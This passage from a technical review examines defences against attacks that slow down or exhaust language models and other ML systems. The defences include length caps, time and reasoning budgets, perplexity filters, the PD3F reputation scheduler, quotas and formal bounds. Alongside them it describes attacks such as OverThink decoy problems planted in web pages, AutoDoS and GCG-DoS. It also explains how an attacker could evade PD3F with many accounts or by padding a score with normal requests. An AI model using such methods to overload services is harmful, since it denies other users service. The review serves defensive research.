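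For streamed text, Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message if none is ready. At one token every 80 milliseconds, this adds 4 to 13 milliseconds per token and less than 10% to the traffic. At one every 10 milliseconds, it adds almost no delay but 50% to 300% more traffic. They say this defense stops their attack completely. The time at which the reply ends would still reveal its length, since 100 tokens take 8 seconds at the slower rate and 300 take 24.

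The next table compares defences that researchers tested against attacks that use packet sizes. The first three rows show how often the attacker identified the right question, and the last three use McDonald and Bar Or's score.

| Defence | System | Before | After | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad every packet to 1,024 bytes | REST | 100% | 2% | 230 times as much token data |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | REST | 100% | 27% to 34% | 5 to 8 times as much token data |
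| Send tokens after every 20 rounds | REST | 100% | 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
| Add random text | GPT-4o mini, Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Not given |
| Send tokens in groups of five | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Not given |
| Add fake packets | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

Padding to a constant size was the only defence in the table that made the attack no better than guessing. The 230-fold increase in size counts only the bytes of text. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude 3's server used about 150 bytes to send each token, and with that overhead included, total traffic would grow only about eightfold.

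GPT-4o mini is harder to protect with the other defences. McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. Microsoft also suggests that users turn streaming off, which hides the time between tokens and the size of each piece. An observer can still see the total response time and the length of the reply, which were enough for Zhang and colleagues to infer the language of a translation.

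## Limits, detectors and proofs that bound running time

Every length cap restricts the running time of slow inputs to some extent, but the fourth premise is that the limits operators ordinarily set do not keep it under control. It is hard to find a limit low enough to make an attack pointless without also spoiling ordinary users' answers.

### Length caps

The table shows how much an attack could slow a captioner that normally writes ten tokens. The latency column assumes that encoding the picture takes 40% of the time for an ordinary caption, as the GPU results for *NICGSlowDown* implied. The last column is for the 37-token caption about the man in a green sweatshirt.

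| Length cap | Most decoder calls, as a multiple | Longest latency, as a multiple | A 37-token caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.6 | Cut off about halfway |
| 40 | 4 | 2.8 | Fits |
| 60 | 6 | 4.0 | Fits |
| 300 | 30 | 18.4 | Fits |

A cap of 40 or 60 is a good compromise for captions because it cuts off very few of them and lets an attacker increase running time only by a factor of a few. The fourth premise is therefore weak for captioners with sensible caps.

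Translation is harder to cap. Feng and colleagues conclude that a low cap is impractical, because any cap that would stop an attack would also truncate many legitimate translations. But they considered only one fixed cap for all sentences. An operator could instead set the cap at a multiple of the source length. The table applies this idea to their United Nations data. The last two columns show how long a typical translation could become, as a multiple of its usual length, if the cap were set at the 90th percentile or at the maximum.

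| Languages | Output length ÷ source length, median | 90th percentile | Maximum | Amplification, cap at 90th percentile | Amplification, cap at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 1.10 | 1.47 | 3.00 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Chinese–English | 1.83 | 3.00 | 8.26 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Chinese–Spanish | 1.57 | 2.68 | 8.50 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Chinese–French | 1.63 | 2.85 | 8.29 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Chinese–Russian | 2.25 | 5.00 | 13.75 | 2.2 | 6.1 |

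The looser caps truncate no translations in this collection and still limit amplification to about 6-fold, whereas Feng and colleagues measured a worst case of 128-fold under a fixed cap of 512. The stricter caps cut off one translation in ten. Measuring the source in characters rather than tokens would be safer, because a misspelled word can split into more tokens and so allow a longer output.

Chatbots have no such ratio, since a six-word request may call for an essay. Among the ten most downloaded models that Feng and colleagues list, caps ranged from 50 to 4,096 tokens, and the two highest belonged to models with 7 billion parameters. A cap of 4,096 lets a reply that is normally 400 tokens long grow tenfold, so the fourth premise is much stronger for chatbots.

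### Cut-offs in time and energy

A length cap doesn't limit the extra work within each decoder call, such as the layers that run when an early exit fails. Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the time or energy spent on each input, which covers every kind of extra work. Before releasing a model, the operator measures how much it uses on ordinary inputs and sets a threshold. Any input that takes more than the threshold gets an error message. Shumailov and colleagues think this will often be enough to protect a battery.

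The threshold is hard to transfer between machines. In some of Shumailov and colleagues' black-box tests, two servers with similar configurations differed by up to a factor of ten in time and energy. A time limit long enough for the slower server would allow roughly tenfold amplification on the faster one.

A limit on elapsed time can also make an attack worse. If slow requests fill the server, ordinary requests spend longer waiting, reach the limit and fail. Limiting decoder calls or processor time instead avoids this problem, because waiting doesn't count toward the limit.

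An attacker who knows the threshold can aim just below it. If the limit is three times the ordinary running time, inputs that take 2.9 times as long still get through, and the operator needs enough capacity to serve them.

### Reasoning budgets

A reasoning model can have a separate limit on its reasoning tokens. Some services offer a less strict control by letting users choose the reasoning effort, and a lower setting roughly halved o1's output under the OverThink attack. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues also describes methods that state a token budget in the prompt, stop the reasoning from outside, or give harder questions a larger budget.

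Budgets based on difficulty help an attacker who plants decoy problems, because the decoys are hard and so receive a large budget. A fixed budget limits computation but may leave the user without a good answer. Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens, the user's question needs 160 and the decoy needs 7,300. If the model starts with the decoy, it runs out of tokens before it reaches the question, and the user gets no answer.

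### Detecting costly inputs

Feng and colleagues propose a detector that checks each input before the model processes it, and they report that it works well and adds little overhead. Rejecting an input at this stage avoids all the decoder calls it would have caused.

Such a detector has to tell a harmful typing error from a harmless one. A single inserted character can be enough for an attack, but ordinary users also mistype words, and their mistakes rarely lengthen the output much. An attacker who can query the detector can also discard every candidate input it flags and keep searching. High accuracy on a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't show how well a detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

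A simpler filter rejects text with high perplexity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, measured perplexity on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Ordinary requests had a perplexity of 14.6, and prompts from GCG-DoS, an attack that searches for strings of tokens, had 5,104. AutoDoS prompts, which ask for a great deal of work in readable language, had 3.4. A perplexity filter would therefore catch the garbled GCG-DoS prompts but miss the AutoDoS prompts, because their perplexity is lower than that of ordinary requests.

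Other detectors monitor the model as it generates output. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes RecurrentDetector, which halts generation when it finds repeating patterns in the model's internal activity. This should stop loops, but it may miss a model working through a decoy, since that work need not be repetitive.

### Scoring users by the cost of their requests

PD3F is a defence that combines detection with scheduling. When a request finishes, the software records its running time T, its peak processor use G, its peak memory use M, and the input and output lengths L_in and L_out. It then calculates a consumption index,

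I_c = ‖(T, G, L_out)‖ / ‖(T, G, L_out) for an average ordinary request‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A second index measures how closely the pattern of T, M, L_in and L_out resembles that of an average ordinary request. The normal range for each index comes from the quartiles of past ordinary requests.

As written, the consumption index mostly measures output length, because the formula adds seconds, percentages and tokens without putting them on a common scale. If an average request uses 10 seconds, 95% of the processor and 400 output tokens, and an attack uses 100 seconds, 100% and 4,096 output tokens, the index is 10.0, close to the output length ratio of 10.2.

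Each user has a reputation score, and the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores first. If both indices are abnormal for a request, the user's score falls by γ × I_c, where γ is a constant the operator chooses. If both are normal, the score rises by γ / I_c. Users who wait a long time regain up to γ per round until they are back at their initial score.

The score also sets a soft cap on output length:

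soft cap = L_min + (score / initial score) × (L_max − L_min),

where L_max is the length cap for the whole system and L_min is twice the average output length. If the average is 300 tokens and L_max is 4,096, a new user has a soft cap of 4,096, a user whose score has halved has 2,348, and a user with a score of zero has 600. Beyond the soft cap, the software changes the end token's score to make it more likely, especially if the output repeats itself. (The printed formula multiplies the end token's score by a factor. If the score is negative, this could make the end token less likely until the bonus for repetition outweighs it.)

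### How well PD3F works

The detector's precision averaged about 99%, but on Mistral-7B between 4.9% and 6.6% of the requests it flagged were ordinary ones. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that it works without false positives. One of their tables gives a recall of 0.90 for AutoDoS on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which means the detector missed a tenth of the attacks, but another table shows none missed.

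False alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms on a service that gets few attacks. In the Mistral test for AutoDoS, 5.35% of flagged requests were ordinary. If the test contained equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, the detector flagged about 5.7% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, the detector would flag all 100 attacks and about 560 ordinary requests, so 85% of its alarms would be false. A false alarm only lowers the user's score rather than rejecting the request, but someone who often needs long answers could repeatedly lose priority.

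The table shows how many ordinary requests the server completed per minute on two sizes of Llama 3.1. In the last column, the server took users in turn, without using their scores.

| Model | No attack, first come, first served | No attack, PD3F | AutoDoS, PD3F | AutoDoS, users in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.27 | 8.54 | 1.71 | 0.82 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

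During the attack, the scores doubled or nearly tripled the number of ordinary requests the server completed. But the smaller model still completed only a fifth as many as it did without an attack, so PD3F leaves much of the harm in place. Without the soft caps, processing all the requests took 1.3 to 3.6 times as long, depending on the model and the attack.

Zhang and colleagues say that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack, which is roughly true for five of the six models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, however, the same 50 requests took 7,916 seconds with PD3F and 4,750 seconds when served first-come, first-served. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because taking users in turn gave 4,807 seconds. Calculating the scores can't explain the difference either, since that took less than a hundredth of a second per round.

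PD3F's effect on answer quality is uncertain. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three models tested scored 4 or 5 percentage points lower with PD3F, but each model answered only 100 questions, so each drop could be due to chance. On arithmetic problems, one model's score rose from 72% to 90% with PD3F. A defence that ends answers early seems unlikely to have caused that rise, so the comparison probably isn't precise enough to reveal a small loss.

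The researchers ran the test server one request at a time to make the defence as effective as possible. With this setting, a long request at the front of the queue blocks every request behind it. Continuous batching largely prevents this blocking, so the improvement of up to 500% over first come, first served may be much smaller on a modern server.

All three attacks in the experiments date from 2024, before PD3F existed. An attacker who knows the scoring rule has at least two ways to get around it. First, PD3F needs the output length to calculate its index, so it can detect an attack only after the model has generated the output. Someone with a hundred accounts can therefore get a hundred full-length outputs before the accounts' scores fall. Second, an attacker can use normal requests to restore a lowered score. An attack with an index of 10 lowers the score by 10γ, and a normal request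 with an index of 0.5 raises it by 2γ, so five short requests offset one attack.

### Quotas, fair shares and prices

Serving users in turn gives each the same number of requests, even though some requests take more work than others. If ten ordinary users each get 300 tokens per turn and an attacker gets 4,096, the attacker receives 4,096 of every 7,096 tokens, or 58%. If the server gave each user an equal share of tokens, the attacker would receive 9%. A rate limit that counts tokens has the same advantage over one that counts requests.

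Memory needs its own quota, because long requests do most of their harm to other users once the KV cache is full. A server with 40 gigabytes of cache and ten users could allow each user 4 gigabytes, which is about 30,000 tokens for a model that uses 131,072 bytes per token. A rigid quota would refuse a user with a 50,000-token document even when the server was nearly empty, so it is better to apply the quota only when memory runs short.

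All these limits depend on each person having only one account. Requiring a payment card makes extra accounts more expensive, but it also excludes some legitimate users.

Operators can also charge for the work a request causes. A price per output token reflects that work only roughly, because reads from the cache grow faster than the length of the output. A price that also covered memory and how long it is occupied would be closer to the real cost, but harder for customers to predict. Pricing does not deter an attacker who hides a decoy in a web page, because other people pay for the extra work.

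### Training models to stop sooner

Training can make the stopping decision itself more reliable. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2019 training text generators on examples of slowdown attacks, but left this for future work. For image classifiers with early exits, such training roughly halved the amplification but lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists newer methods, including training that penalises repeated tokens, training that randomly drops the model's attention to repeated words, and rewards for reasoning within a budget. According to the survey, most remedies for long reasoning aim to make ordinary use more efficient, and few address attackers.

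A method that shortens only ordinary outputs can increase amplification. If training reduces the average reply from 600 tokens to 300, but an attacker can still reach a cap of 4,096, amplification rises from 6.8 to 13.7. The most demanding request needs no more computation than before, and the operator saves money on ordinary traffic. But if the operator then halves the number of servers, each attack request takes up twice as large a share of the remaining capacity.

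### Proving that an output stays short

The length cap already guarantees that every output has at most M tokens, so a proof about the model's weights is useful only if it establishes a limit below M. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang and colleagues tried to prove that no picture within δ of a given one could make the model produce a caption longer than the correct one.

They turned the question into a mixed-integer program, which has a quantity to maximise, subject to linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Software for such problems rules out whole groups of possibilities at once and, given enough time, finds the true maximum.

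Each pixel becomes a variable that can range from δ below its original value to δ above it. Most of the network's layers are already linear equations. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs an extra variable b that is either 0 or 1. Suppose the number v going into ReLU lies between −2 and 3, and w comes out. The program then requires

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ 3b and w ≤ v + 2(1 − b).

If b is 0, the first and third conditions force w to be 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force w to equal v. The four conditions therefore reproduce ReLU exactly.

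Greedy decoding works in a similar way. At each step, every token in the vocabulary has a variable that is 0 or 1, and further inequalities ensure that only the highest-scoring token can have a 1. The program multiplies each token's embedding by its variable and adds the results, which leaves the chosen token's embedding as the next input to the decoder.

The program contains one copy of the decoder for each of K steps. At each step it calculates

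the highest score of any other token − the score of the end token,

and it looks for the picture that makes the smallest of these K differences as large as possible. If the differences for some picture are 4, 2 and −1, the smallest is −1 and the caption stops at the third step. If the best achievable value is positive, the software has found a picture that keeps the model writing past step K. If it is negative, the end token wins at some step for every allowed picture, which proves the limit.

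The experiment used the small digit-listing captioner, whose input is a strip of 28 by 112 pixels and whose decoder has an internal state of only 32 numbers. Wang and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per picture. For very small changes, the software proved that no attack could succeed. As δ grew, more searches ran out of time, and for many pictures the software found neither a proof nor an attack.

The main obstacle is the number of binary variables, since each additional one can double the search. When δ is small, the program can often determine in advance whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, so it doesn't have to search both cases. A larger δ leaves more of these signs undetermined, and the uncertainty builds up across layers and steps. The vocabulary adds one binary variable per token per step, so ten digits and an end token over four steps need 44, while a vocabulary of 11,569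 tokens over 60 steps needs 694,140.

Many captioners and translators, including Show and Tell, also use curved functions or multiply variables together, which linear conditions can only approximate. Wang and colleagues ran the proof method only on the digit model, so it remained unclear why Show and Tell had resisted their attack. Their proofs also assume greedy decoding and pictures close to a known one, so they don't cover every picture a public service might receive.

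Proofs about energy can cover far larger networks. For seven image classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues calculated the highest possible share of non-zero activations over all pictures. They used interval bound propagation, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. A unit can never be active if both values are zero. The calculation needs no search, so it is fast even for a network with a hundred layers.

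The resulting limits were 3% to 16% above the average for natural images. They hold for every input, but most are barely stricter than assuming that nothing is ever zero; the limit for ResNet-50 was 99.8%. A similar calculation for a captioner would probably lose precision at every step until it no longer ruled out any length. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues still list security guarantees for resource use as future research.

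### When the budget runs out

Industry guidance relies on ordinary limits more than on proofs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It recommends restricting input size, setting quotas and timeouts, and monitoring for unusual use. It also recommends designing systems to keep some functions working under heavy load instead of failing completely.

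When a system reaches a limit, what it should return depends on the task. A classifier with early exits can return the prediction from the last exit it reached. A translator can return the sentences it has finished and mark the rest as untranslated. These partial results are still useful to the user, whereas a bare error message would help an attacker who had altered someone else's input to deny them a result.

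An incomplete answer needs a clear label. A caption that breaks off after "a man standing in front of" is clearly unfinished, but forcing the end token, as PD3F does, may produce text that looks complete but lacks its last step. The label should also mark the request as one that other software should not retry automatically. If a program repeats a failed request three times, one input from an attacker causes four times the work.

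A car can't wait for a better answer or act on a partial one. As a fallback, Shumailov and colleagues suggest slowing to a stop in the lane and alerting the driver. This fallback has to work without the slow model and start early enough to leave room for braking.
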